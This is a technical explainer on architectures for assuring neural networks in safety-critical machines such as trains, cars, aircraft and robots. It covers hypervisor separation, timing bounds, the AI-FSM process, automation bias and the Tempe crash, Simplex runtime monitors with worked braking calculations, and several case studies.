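Nesti and colleagues split one AMD chip into two domains using a hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware and divides it between virtual machines. The network runs under Linux in the "rich" domain, which the designers assume is untrustworthy. The "safe" domain contains the monitor and a simple backup controller, and handles the sensors and actuators. The network's commands can therefore reach the motors only through the safe domain, which can disconnect the network.

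The hypervisor also divides the cache, a small fast memory close to the processor cores, and reserves part of the main memory's bandwidth for each domain. Otherwise, the AI software could slow down the monitor without touching its data. The separation has drawbacks, since each device has to belong to one domain and messages between domains take time. Nesti and colleagues warn that this delay can make the controlled machine unstable if designers do not allow for it.

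#### Bounded execution time

A correct answer that arrives too late may be useless, so safety engineers look for an upper bound on how long a program can take. Graphics processors make this bound hard to find because their designers optimise average speed rather than the worst case.

Shared memory is part of the problem. *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) models the Jetson AGX Xavier, an earlier computer in the same family, to find where its components can interfere. The GPU has 512 cores of its own but shares the main memory and memory controller with the CPU, so a neural network running on the GPU can delay a monitor running on the CPU.

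*COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU* (2024) found that interference on the Xavier's graphics processor causes significant slowdowns and variable execution times. It proposes intercepting requests to the graphics processor and letting only one application use it at a time. All the strategies tested reduced the effect of interference on individual operations, and two achieved isolation. Programs that rely on the ordinary processor and the graphics processor working together lost some performance. The paper does not cover interference between the two processors, so the monitor in the example above could still be late.

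Results can also depend heavily on which network engineers test. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) measured several processes sharing the graphics processor of a Jetson Orin. Processes running ResNet18, a small image classifier, did not interfere with each other because the model left much of the processor unused. A larger detector might give a different result on the same board. Programs also share electrical power, so two programs on separate cores can still slow each other down if the board lowers its clock speed to stay within its power limit. Power consumption was a limiting factor on the small Orin Nano, so the study repeated experiments from that board on the Orin AGX, which can draw twice as much power.

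SAFEXPLAIN's approach has two steps. Engineers first configure the platform to remove as much of the variation as they can. They then use probabilistic timing analysis for the rest, which means measuring many runs and estimating from the slowest ones how often the program would exceed a given time limit. Suppose the analysis gives a limit that the detector exceeds once in a billion runs. At 36,000 runs an hour, the expected rate is

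36,000 runs per hour × 10⁻⁹ overruns per run = 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ overruns per hour,

or about one every three years of continuous operation. For overruns to occur only once in a billion hours, the probability per run would have to be below 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Nobody can measure such a small probability directly, so the estimate depends on the slowest measured runs being representative. A rare slow mode can invalidate the estimate. If an unlucky combination of memory accesses occurs once in 100,000 runs, a test of 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it. The project's researchers also worked on this problem, and their publications listed on CORDIS include a 2025 paper on detecting rare mixtures in the tails of timing data.

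A fallback reduces the need for such extreme estimates. In Nesti and colleagues' design, the safe domain can switch to the backup controller if the network misses a deadline. The monitor and the backup then need a firm time limit, but the network can occasionally be late. The fallback works less well once the AI carries out the safety function, because the system loses detection while the network is late, and the backup may have no other way to detect a person on the track.

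#### Detection of hardware faults

The last requirement, that something outside the main processor must detect when the processor has failed, corresponds to Level 3 of E-gas. According to NVIDIA, the hardware of Thor, Orin's successor, includes a "safety island" with its own power rail and clocks. A separate microcontroller on the carrier board also monitors faults and triggers safe reactions, like the monitoring chip in a car's engine computer. NVIDIA also lists firewalls inside the chip, a watchdog for the graphics processor, and monitors for clock, voltage and temperature. A software package reports hardware errors to the safety island and the microcontroller.

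It is less certain whether a Jetson Orin can meet such requirements in a product. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Jetson AGX Orin Safety report*, a respondent wrote that the Jetson line cannot provide the functional safety needed to control a car and that developers would have to use NVIDIA's Drive hardware. A forum reply is weak evidence, but even if a pattern works on a development board, the board itself may not be acceptable in a train.

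Redundancy can catch some faults that monitors miss. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Safexplain* describes software the center developed for this purpose. The software runs redundant copies of AI models with deliberate differences between them, so that a single hardware fault or wrong prediction is less likely to cause a failure. The method needs no special hardware, so engineers can add it to an existing chip, but the copies still share that chip's power supply and camera input.

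### The AI-FSM development process

An architecture limits the effect of errors during operation, while functional safety management (FSM) is the set of procedures for preventing errors during development. HiPEAC's *Towards functional safety management for AI-based critical systems* describes AI development as conflicting directly with FSM, and IKERLAN's researchers developed AI-FSM in response.

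SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024) is an annex that developers use alongside their existing procedures. It keeps the V-shaped process of conventional safety engineering and adds steps for AI. According to CORDIS, the project's safety lifecycle defines how developers should set up training and validation data, train the model and operate it.

For the example train, the process might begin with the goal that the train must not hit a person it could have avoided. From this, engineers derive a requirement for the detector, such as finding a standing adult at 800 m in daylight. They then turn that into requirements for the data, including how many images must show people at that distance, in dark clothing or partly behind a post. During training, they record which data and settings produced which version of the network. They keep a separate set of images for validation, because a network can do well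 on images it has learned from. Finally, they test the network again on the train's own computer, because developers often convert a network to less precise arithmetic to make it run faster, and the converted version can give different answers on difficult images.

CORDIS reports that "relevant entities in the domain" have assessed the lifecycle positively, but does not name them. Approving a product would also take more than a positive assessment of the process. The licence for AI-FSM excludes commercial use, so a manufacturer would probably need separate permission to base its own procedures on the text.

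AI-FSM is based on the principle that AI software inherits safety requirements, so developers should treat it like any other software in the system. Winther and Fredriksen's safe use of AI instead leaves the network with as few safety requirements as possible. The two approaches are compatible at the lower levels. If the driver or a conventional speed limit provides the protection, the network inherits few requirements, and AI-FSM mainly helps to make it useful and reliable. If only the network can detect a person on the track, it inherits the requirement to do so. Following AI-FSM can then show that the developers chose their data carefully and tested the right version, but they still need separate evidence that the network detects people often enough.

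## Assisted operation, where the AI informs and a person decides

In assisted operation, the person who receives the neural network's advice provides the protection. On the example train, that person is the driver. The safety argument is short, but it assumes that the driver will notice when the advice is wrong or missing.

The pattern must guarantee three things:

- The AI cannot disturb the conventional safety function.
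- The person gets the information in time and with its uncertainty.
- The person can still do the task without the AI.

Engineers can test the separation from the safety function mostly in a laboratory. Testing the other two guarantees requires trials with people, which take longer and give less certain results.

### Keeping the AI away from the brakes

The simplest way to protect the train's conventional speed supervision is to give the detector its own camera, computer and power supply, and a connection that can only send messages to the display. If the detector shares a computer with other functions, it needs the memory separation and time limits that any shared chip requires. Engineers test the protection by deliberately crashing the detector or letting it flood the network with messages, then confirming that the train protection system still commands the brakes on time.

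Systems can interfere with each other even without a data connection. Two radars on the same frequency can disturb each other, a problem that contributed to the Tempe crash described below. A detector can also interfere through the driver, for example if its alarm drowns out the warning that the train is going too fast. The train protection system would still brake, but the driver would lose the chance to slow down first. Tests should therefore sound both alarms at once.

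### Giving the driver enough time

The example train needs 794 m to stop from 120 km/h once the brakes are on. A driver who takes 5 seconds to notice a warning, decide and brake adds

33.3 m/s × 5 s ≈ 167 m,

for a total of 961 m, or about 1,078 m including the time the brakes need to build up. Leaving out the build-up, a warning at 794 m would be too late, and the train would still be travelling at about 55 km/h when it reached the person. To stop in time after a warning at that distance, it could travel no faster than about 108 km/h.

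The 5-second figure is an example, and a real one would have to come from trials in which drivers do not know when a warning is coming. Slow reactions matter more than the average, since each extra second adds 33 m. A designer might use the time within which 95 out of 100 drivers react.

A harder problem is that drivers cannot check the warning by looking out of the window. They detect a person at only about 240 m in daylight, so after a warning at 961 m they have only the detector's output to go on for about the first 700 m. If they brake at every warning, they are in effect letting the AI decide, but if they wait until they can see the person, they will brake too late. An enlarged camera image of the suspected obstacle might help, but looking at it for two seconds would use up another 67 m.

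If the display gives a probability with each warning, engineers can check it against the records. About 60 of every 100 warnings marked 60% should turn out to be real obstacles. Even accurate probabilities won't help much if most warnings are false. A driver who gets one false warning a week and one real one every two years sees about 100 false warnings for each real one. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an aid, which is the opposite error to relying on it too much.

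### Keeping the person able to work without it

Driving a train depends heavily on memory. Hunter, McDermid and Burton interviewed eight UK rail professionals for *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025), and some described spending weeks or months riding in the cab to learn a new route before taking an exam. Drivers need to know where the signals and level crossings are before they can see them. If a detector prompts them, that knowledge may fade. A railway could guard against this by scheduling runs with the detector switched off and comparing what drivers notice with what they noticed before it was installed.

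The railway also has to avoid trading the safety gain for other benefits. If it raises the speed limit because the detector has a longer range than drivers' eyesight, a driver whose detector fails can no longer do the task as safely as before. Safety would then depend on the AI, even if it is still called advisory.

The interviewees liked the idea of driver aids, especially for reading signs and signals, but did not think the industry was ready to remove drivers. The drivers' union ASLEF helped recruit the interviewees, so their caution about driverless trains is not very surprising. An aid for reading signals suits assisted operation well because the driver can check its output by looking at the signal.

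### How well people catch an AI's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

Experience only partly protects people against wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. The experimenters deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Correct suggestions probably raised the higher figures, so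 these drops may overstate how much worse the readers did than they would have done alone, but the effect is still very large for specialists.

Other experiments find much lower rates. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made their own identification before they saw the AI's, and both groups switched to a wrong recommendation 9% of the time or less. Committing to an answer first may have helped, but the tasks are too different from reading mammograms for a direct comparison. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, and for a train driver, a detector that fails to give a warning is at least as dangerous.

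The effort required seems to affect whether people correct an AI's errors. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 participants labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct the AI's errors when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, reports that the evidence on time pressure is mixed.

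Automation bias undermines the main argument for combining a person with an AI, which is that each catches what the other misses. Suppose a driver alone misses 10% of obstacles and the detector misses 5%. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 0.5%. If the driver looks up only when the detector gives a warning, the pair misses at least 5%, ten times as many. With a detector that misses 20%, a driver who relies on it this way does worse than a driver with no detector.

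### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted an experimental automated driving system to a Volvo, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The system did much more than give advice, but Uber relied on the operator to step in during an emergency, which is the same assumption that assisted operation makes. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

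- **About 6 seconds before impact:** the operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show.
- **5.6 seconds:** the system detects the pedestrian. It classifies her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each change makes it discard her earlier positions, so it cannot predict her path.
- **3.9 seconds:** the car comes out of a bend, and an attentive driver would have the pedestrian in view.
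- **1.2 seconds:** the system recognises that a collision is imminent. Avoiding it would take harder braking than the system is allowed to use, so it holds back for one second in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take over.
- **About 1 second:** the operator looks up.
- **0.02 seconds:** she starts to steer. The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. This operator had reacted quickly to an alert about 19 minutes before the crash, taking control 3 seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. Just before the crash, the tablet beside her showed no alert, even though the system had spent more than 4 seconds tracking something it could not identify. According to the NTSB's braking calculations,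 full braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have stopped the car in time, so an immediate warning followed by another 3-second reaction would have been just early enough. However, if the system warned her about every object it briefly failed to identify, she would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She had already completed this route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB calls such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should. It cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Improving the system can therefore make its supervisor less effective.

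Uber had removed two other protections. The Volvo came with conventional automatic emergency braking, but this was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for which system took priority if both sent commands. In a simulation by Volvo, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a closed-course test with a dummy and a bicycle, the standard car also either avoided the collision or slowed down a lot. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on priority rules so that both systems could run at the same time.

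A second operator was the other missing protection. Until autumn 2017, each test car had two operators, one watching the road and the other recording events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver and provided a tablet to make recording easier. This change allowed Uber to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but Uber rarely reviewed the video.

### Flying with one pilot awake

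Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a similar reduction on long flights, in which one pilot sleeps during the cruise while the other flies alone with more automation. EASA commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This does not establish that the idea is unsafe, because the manufacturers had not disclosed all their planned systems and procedures.

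The study identifies several jobs that a second pilot does almost incidentally. They notice when the other pilot sweats, closes their eyes or makes illogical inputs, and can ask what is wrong. Sensors are slower and less accurate at detecting these problems. Software could look for strange inputs, but in cruise a healthy pilot may make no inputs for a long time. The second pilot also cross-checks decisions, and the study found no technical or procedural substitute for that.

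Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. Each crew flew two scenarios, one with a sick passenger and one with a double hydraulic failure, while the captain was out of the cockpit. In 8 of the 18 runs, the lone pilot diverted to another airport without waiting for the captain to return and complete a 15-minute recovery period. Four of those crews chose a different airport once the captain was back on duty. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after a hydraulic failure, and noticed only because this set off another alarm. Nine crews are too few to estimate how often such errors would happen, but the changed diversions illustrate what a second opinion contributes.

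*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller trial with five crews in an A320 simulator, in which pilots actually slept. In three crews, the sleeping pilot was woken unexpectedly and then had to deal with an engine fire. These crews completed the measured actions as quickly as the two whose rest had ended normally. However, one of the three woken pilots did not consider himself fit to act, so his colleague handled the fire alone, with more effort. Pilots also reported more fatigue and boredom when only one of them was at the controls.

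The time a person needs to take over can therefore range from the 3 seconds in the Tempe car to many minutes. The final report cites research in which grogginess after waking lasted up to 35 minutes. In January 2025, EASA postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

### Blame for errors the operator could not catch

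A common objection to relying on a human safeguard is that the operator becomes what Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, call a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for AI outputs they did not create and may not understand well enough to correct. In the Tempe case, prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the victim's family out of court. The operator was held criminally liable for endangerment.

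The Uber operator could probably have prevented the crash, so the case only partly supports the objection. But Uber had good reason to expect inattention. In the 11 months up to February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. The objection is stronger for the example train at night, when drivers detect a person at less than 60 m. At 120 km/h, the train covers that distance in 1.8 seconds. If the detector misses the person, the driver cannot stop in time, even though the driver is the safeguard in the safety argument.

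Ryan and colleagues propose settling these responsibilities in the safety case before anyone is hurt. Engineers draw a diagram of who is responsible for each task, mark what could go wrong, such as a late warning or insufficient monitoring, and trace the effect on everyone else. In their diagram of the Tempe crash, failures by several parties add to the risk that the operator carries. Ryan and colleagues also distinguish being answerable, meaning that others can reasonably ask for an explanation, from deserving blame. The diagram could expose tasks that no operator can perform, though it does not make anyone safer by itself. For each AI error that the operator is supposed to catch, the safety case should state what the operator would notice, how much time would remain and what action would still work. If engineers cannot state these things, they should not count the operator as protection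 against that error.

### Ways to strengthen the safeguard

Better interfaces are the most obvious remedy for over-reliance, but adding information does not always help. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also helps. A radiologist can work that way, but a train driver cannot judge an object 900 m away without the AI. A clear picture of the suspected obstacle is probably more useful to the driver than an explanation of the network's reasoning.

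Training can teach people where a system fails and keep their manual skills in practice, but it does less to keep them attentive. The Uber operator in Tempe knew what she was supposed to do. Uber's operators had at least three weeks of training, including exercises with motorised pedestrian dummies, and had instructions to keep their hands close to the wheel and a foot above the brake.

Limits on workload address fatigue and competing tasks. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators per car and limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 hours. The time limit would not have prevented the crash, which happened after about 45 minutes of driving, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor. A second operator might have noticed the phone. Uber also addressed the operator's inattention more directly by installing cameras that sound a chime when the operator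 looks away from the road for several seconds.

The remaining option is to move the safeguard into software. In his slides, *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, computer scientist John Rushby criticises automation that hands control to the pilot without warning when a situation becomes difficult. He proposes independent monitors that check the system's behaviour against explicit safety rules, and expects they would have prevented the Tempe crash. The tests of Volvo's emergency braking make this plausible, although Rushby warns that false alarms from such monitors can be dangerous too. The example train has no conventional equivalent that can detect a person on the track. Software could slow the train when a driver does not respond to a warning, but it would be acting on the neural network's output, so the AI would no longer only be giving advice.

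## Bounded operation, where the AI acts within enforced limits

In bounded operation, the AI on the example train might choose the speed while a simple conventional program enforces a maximum. This protection depends much less on a driver's attention, but engineers have to find a check that is much simpler than the AI's task and provide something trustworthy to take over when the AI fails the check.

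### The Simplex architecture

A basic doer/checker pair only blocks bad output. This is enough if the machine is safe without a command, as many robot arms are when they stop. A machine that must keep moving needs a replacement command. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues introduced in the 1990s, adds a simple trusted controller to supply one.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one has been proved correct. The fast program may rearrange the items but cannot add, change or delete any. A checker then reads through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list, so the final result is always correct, whatever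 errors the fast program makes.

Controlling a machine is harder because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex therefore uses a weaker test, which is whether the trusted controller could still recover after the command. The states from which it can recover form the recoverable region. Each control cycle has four steps:

1. The AI controller receives the state of the machine and proposes a command.
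2. A monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to and checks that it lies in the recoverable region.
3. If it does, the command goes to the motors or brakes. If it doesn't, or if no command arrives in time, the trusted controller takes over.
4. The AI gets control back only when the machine is well inside the region, so that the two controllers don't keep swapping.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two sets of flight control software. The normal software is sophisticated and was new when the aircraft was introduced. The secondary software uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal software is in control, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary software can handle.

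Engineers call this family of designs runtime assurance. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), it aims to restrict what the AI is allowed to do rather than make the AI itself verifiable. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) find the evidence that it works in aviation compelling, and cite an automatic system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground.

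### What the guarantee depends on

The safety argument is by induction. If the machine starts in the recoverable region and every accepted command keeps it there, it never leaves, whatever the AI proposes. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for driverless cars. The guarantee holds only if the proof's assumptions do, which in practice means four things have to be true.

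The limit must be correct. Engineers can rarely calculate the recoverable region exactly, so they use a smaller region that they are confident lies inside it. For a train, the region depends on the brakes and the rails. A train at 83 km/h that brakes at 0.7 m/s² after a one-second delay stops in about 400 m. If wet leaves reduce the deceleration to 0.5 m/s², it needs about 550 m, so a limit that assumes 0.7 m/s² is wrong.

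The checker must be independent. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the checker or the trusted controller, or stop them from running on time. On a shared chip, this requires the same memory separation and time limits as any such pattern.

The monitor's measurements must be trustworthy. If engineers know how often a monitor misses a dangerous state or reacts late, they can calculate a bound on the risk of failure over a given period. They cannot do this if an attacker corrupts the measurements, because the errors then have no stable rate. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) examines when a monitor can still evaluate its switching condition under such an attack, and reports finding no earlier work on the problem in its survey.

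Finally, the switch must happen early enough. Even if a check passes now, the next one, a second later, may come too late, as the train example shows.

### A speed limit for the train

Suppose the checker knows the clear distance *d*, which is the length of track ahead that is free of obstacles. After the checker commands the brakes, a delay *t* passes before they work, and the train then slows down at a constant rate *a*. At speed *v*, it travels *vt* during the delay and *v*²/2*a* while braking. It stops in time if

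vt + v²/2a ≤ d.

Multiplying by 2*a* and rearranging gives v² + 2atv − 2ad ≤ 0. The highest speed that satisfies this is the positive solution of the quadratic equation:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at.

For *d* = 400 m, *a* = 0.7 m/s² and *t* = 1 s, the square root is √(0.49 + 560) ≈ 23.7. Subtracting 0.7 gives about 23 m/s, or 83 km/h. To run at 120 km/h, the train would need a clear distance of about 827 m.

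The check takes a few lines of code and works for any AI controller. Whether the AI saves energy, keeps to the timetable or drives badly, it cannot go faster than the limit. The check is a simplified version of the braking curve that European train protection already enforces on human drivers.

The time between checks also matters. Suppose the train is travelling at 82 km/h towards an obstacle 400 m away, so the check passes. If the next check comes one second later, the obstacle is only 377 m away and the limit has fallen to about 80 km/h. The checker now commands the brakes, but the train needs 393 m to stop, 16 m more than it has. The simplest remedy is to add the time between checks to *t*. With *t* = 2 s, the limit at 400 m is about 80 km/h, which keeps the train safe until the next check. If the AI could accelerate the train between checks, the calculation would have to allow for that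 too.

### When the clear distance comes from the AI

The calculation above assumed that *d* was correct. On an open line, the most obvious source of *d* is the neural network that monitors the track. Suppose a person is standing 400 m ahead, but the network classifies the next 800 m as clear. The checker calculates a limit of 118 km/h and accepts that speed. Even if the network corrects this error immediately, the train will be travelling at about 85 km/h when it reaches the person. If the network never detects the person, the checker does not brake.

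The checker in this case calculates correctly and runs on time, but it protects only against a bad choice of speed and not against bad perception, which was already the more dangerous error. A block diagram would still show an AI with an independent checker, so a safety case should trace where each input to the checker comes from.

Bansal and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the checker its own obstacle detector, which uses lidar (laser distance scanning) and ordinary geometry. The detector is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at least *kx* + *b* tall, where *x* is the obstacle's distance and the constants *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and algorithm. More distant obstacles must be taller for detection to be guaranteed, so the guaranteed range for a given height sets the highest safe speed. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles do not move towards the car.

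They also prove when a checker may use some of the AI's output. The answer depends on how errors spread through the software:

- The checker may use a function that is independent of the one it protects. Lane detection is their example, because in their design it neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it.
- It may not use a function that feeds the obstacle detector, because one error could then mislead both the detector and its checker.
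- Their proof does not cover functions that use the obstacle detector's results, so they exclude these too.

On the train, this means the checker can't use a distance supplied by the network it is supposed to protect against. It might be able to use a separate network that identifies which track the train is on.

The proof covers the case where obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. When both fail, the checker is weaker than one that uses no AI output. Suppose a lane error leads to an unsafe command with probability 0.1, a missed obstacle leads to one with probability 0.9 unless the checker catches it, and a lane error makes the checker miss the obstacle half the time. By the formulas of Bansal and colleagues, the probability of an unsafe command when both fail is then 0.1 with a fully separate checker, about 0.5 with one that uses the lane data, and 0.91 with no checker. Whether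 the added risk is marginal, as they describe it, depends on how often the two functions fail together. In their tests, one end-to-end network produced both outputs, so heavy rain or glare could plausibly affect both.

### How the integrity requirements are divided

A checker also reduces how much evidence the AI needs. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, for the most critical functions, to level E. If a single piece of software performs one of the most critical functions, all of it has to meet level A. With a checker, developers usually build the checker to level A and the complicated function to level C. Sha describes flight guidance software that is too complex to certify above level C and that steers a level A autopilot.

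IEC 61508 limits such savings. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki explain that when software implements safety functions at different integrity levels, all of it must meet the highest level unless the developers can show that the parts are independent. If a SIL 3 checker shares a processor core with a SIL 1 AI and nothing separates them, the AI must also meet SIL 3, which removes much of the economic reason for having a checker.

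Fenn and colleagues, who work at BAE Systems, the University of York and NASA's Ames Research Center, examined whether the division between levels A and C still works when the complicated function is a neural network. They list three conditions:

1. The AI function must reach at least level C.
2. The monitor must detect every failure of the AI function under all operating conditions.
3. No failure of the AI function may cause the monitor to fail.

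They expect that separation can satisfy the third condition but are unsure whether the other two are feasible. For the first, there is no generally accepted way to determine a neural network's failure rate or to demonstrate that its development was rigorous enough. Level C reduces the requirements but does not remove them. Designers can also claim the reduction only once, so they cannot put one monitor inside another to lower the AI's level again.

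An image classifier is harder to monitor than conventional software. A monitor for conventional software can often check that inputs and outputs stay within a known range, but a classifier can give an ordinary answer that is wrong. Many monitors that recognise unfamiliar inputs are also machine-learnt, so they would need the same evidence as the classifier. Even then, some inputs that resemble the training data still produce unexpected errors, and engineers can't write a specification for errors they don't know about.

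Designers also have to decide where the AI function ends. Neural networks usually come with conventional code that prepares their input, for example by rescaling an image or removing empty values. Sharing the prepared input with the monitor would be convenient, but the code would then have to meet level A, as the monitor does. If it stays at level C, an error in it could cause both the network and the monitor to produce wrong results.

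Fenn and colleagues consider the established patterns valid in principle for AI, but expect the monitors to be more complicated and expensive. The added expense matters because separating the monitor from the function saves money only if the monitor costs much less to develop than the function.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration of the whole mechanism when they used their two-domain chip design to control a pendulum and a small rover. The pendulum stands upright on the end of a rotating arm and falls over if the motor reacts wrongly. A small neural network with 769 parameters normally balances it, with a conventional linear controller as the fallback.

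The state **x** consists of two angles and their rates of change. To define the recoverable region, the researchers calculated a matrix *P* so that the linear controller can recover from any state where **x**ᵀ*P***x** is less than 1. This number measures how close the pendulum is to falling. When it reaches 1, the monitor switches to the linear controller. The monitor returns control to the network only when the number falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between the two.

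When someone pushed the pendulum, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the linear controller, which steadied the pendulum, and the network then took over again. Calculating the number took less than half a microsecond. The full round trip through the network took up to 3.98 milliseconds in 10,000 measurements, just under the 4 milliseconds available. A longer test could easily include a run that exceeds this limit, although the monitor would then switch to the fallback.

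The design omits one step of the Simplex argument, because the monitor checks the pendulum's current state but not the state that the next command would produce. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a bad command could in theory push the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the monitor reacts. They accepted this risk because their estimate of the region was cautious and the problem never occurred in their tests. That is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but a safety case would need the monitor to predict the effect of each command.

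The rover uses a neural network to steer along a corridor about 20 m long. The rover has no exact recoverable region, so the system uses three zones based on the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safe controller limits the speed to 1.5 m/s in the first zone and 1 m/s in the second. In the third, it stops the rover until a person confirms it may continue. The monitor measures distances using only lidar, not the camera, so it does not depend on the AI for them.

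The researchers tested the zones in three ways:

- They commanded the rover to drive at a wall at its top speed of about 3 m/s, and it stopped without touching it.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle.
- They simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved along the corridor and the monitor repeatedly slowed it down, but it reached the end without a collision or a safety stop.

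These tests show that the mechanism works, but they are too few to estimate how often it would fail. The rover slides on the smooth floor, so the researchers set the zones by experiment, and the limits apply to that floor. The rover's safe domain ran a reduced version of Linux, while the pendulum's ran a small real-time operating system. The rover's safety therefore depended on the kind of large operating system that the design was meant to treat as untrusted.

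### A battery charge estimator

An electric car cannot directly measure how much charge its battery holds, so it has to estimate it. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network that makes this estimate from voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

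The proposed monitor is a "safety cage", a conventional component that uses voltage and temperature to block charge estimates that could lead to overheating. It only has to detect conditions in which the estimate would be dangerous, which is much easier than determining the exact charge.

But the division between a high-integrity checker and an AI with few safety requirements is rarely as clear as in the diagram, because a monitor that cannot catch every kind of failure leaves some requirements with the AI. Skoglund and colleagues therefore go through the typical failures of a sensor and assign each one to the monitor, the network or both. Developers can handle the failures assigned to the monitor with ordinary methods under ISO 26262. Those assigned to the network, such as an estimate that gets stuck at a plausible value, fall under ISO/PAS 8800, the newer specification for AI in road vehicles.

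Researchers tested how the network reacts to faulty inputs by fixing single bits of its input data at 0 or 1 and comparing the estimates with the originals. Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current and temperature faults. The data alone could not predict this order, since the same type of fault distorted the temperature values most but affected the estimates least. One voltage fault had a significant effect only when the charge was below about 44%, so a test on a nearly full battery would have missed it.

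The researchers tested the network without the monitor and left evaluating the monitor for later. One reason to evaluate it soon is that it also relies on voltage, the input whose faults degraded the network's estimates most in the experiment. If both use the same voltage sensor, a single stuck reading could produce a bad estimate and keep the monitor from detecting it.

### A robot rule drafted with a language model

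In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use AI in two places to keep people safe near an industrial robot. During design, a language model reads a machinery safety standard and helps turn its requirements into a formula. During operation, a vision network locates people, and fixed software applies the formula. The language model does not run during operation, and engineers must verify its formula beforehand, so the model cannot change the rule while someone is near the robot.

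The rule has the same structure as the train's speed limit. The distance between person and robot must be at least

v × T + 1.5 × braking distance,

where *v* is the highest speed at which they can approach each other and *T* is the time from camera image to safety decision. The robot slows down when a person comes near this distance and stops when they cross it.

The system runs on two identical small computers that monitor each other. In 10,000 cycles across three scenes, *T* averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds and never exceeded 58. At an approach speed of 2 m/s, the slowest case adds about 12 cm to the required distance. The highest measured value is reported as the worst case, but measurements alone cannot establish an upper bound.

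In fault-injection tests, the system detected a frozen AI processor in 2 milliseconds and a drop in supply voltage in 38 milliseconds. Detecting a sensor fault took about 2 seconds because the designers chose a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers more than 3 m in that time, so safety would depend on the second computer still having a good image. After the more severe faults, restarting a computer took around 40 seconds, during which the other computer worked alone.

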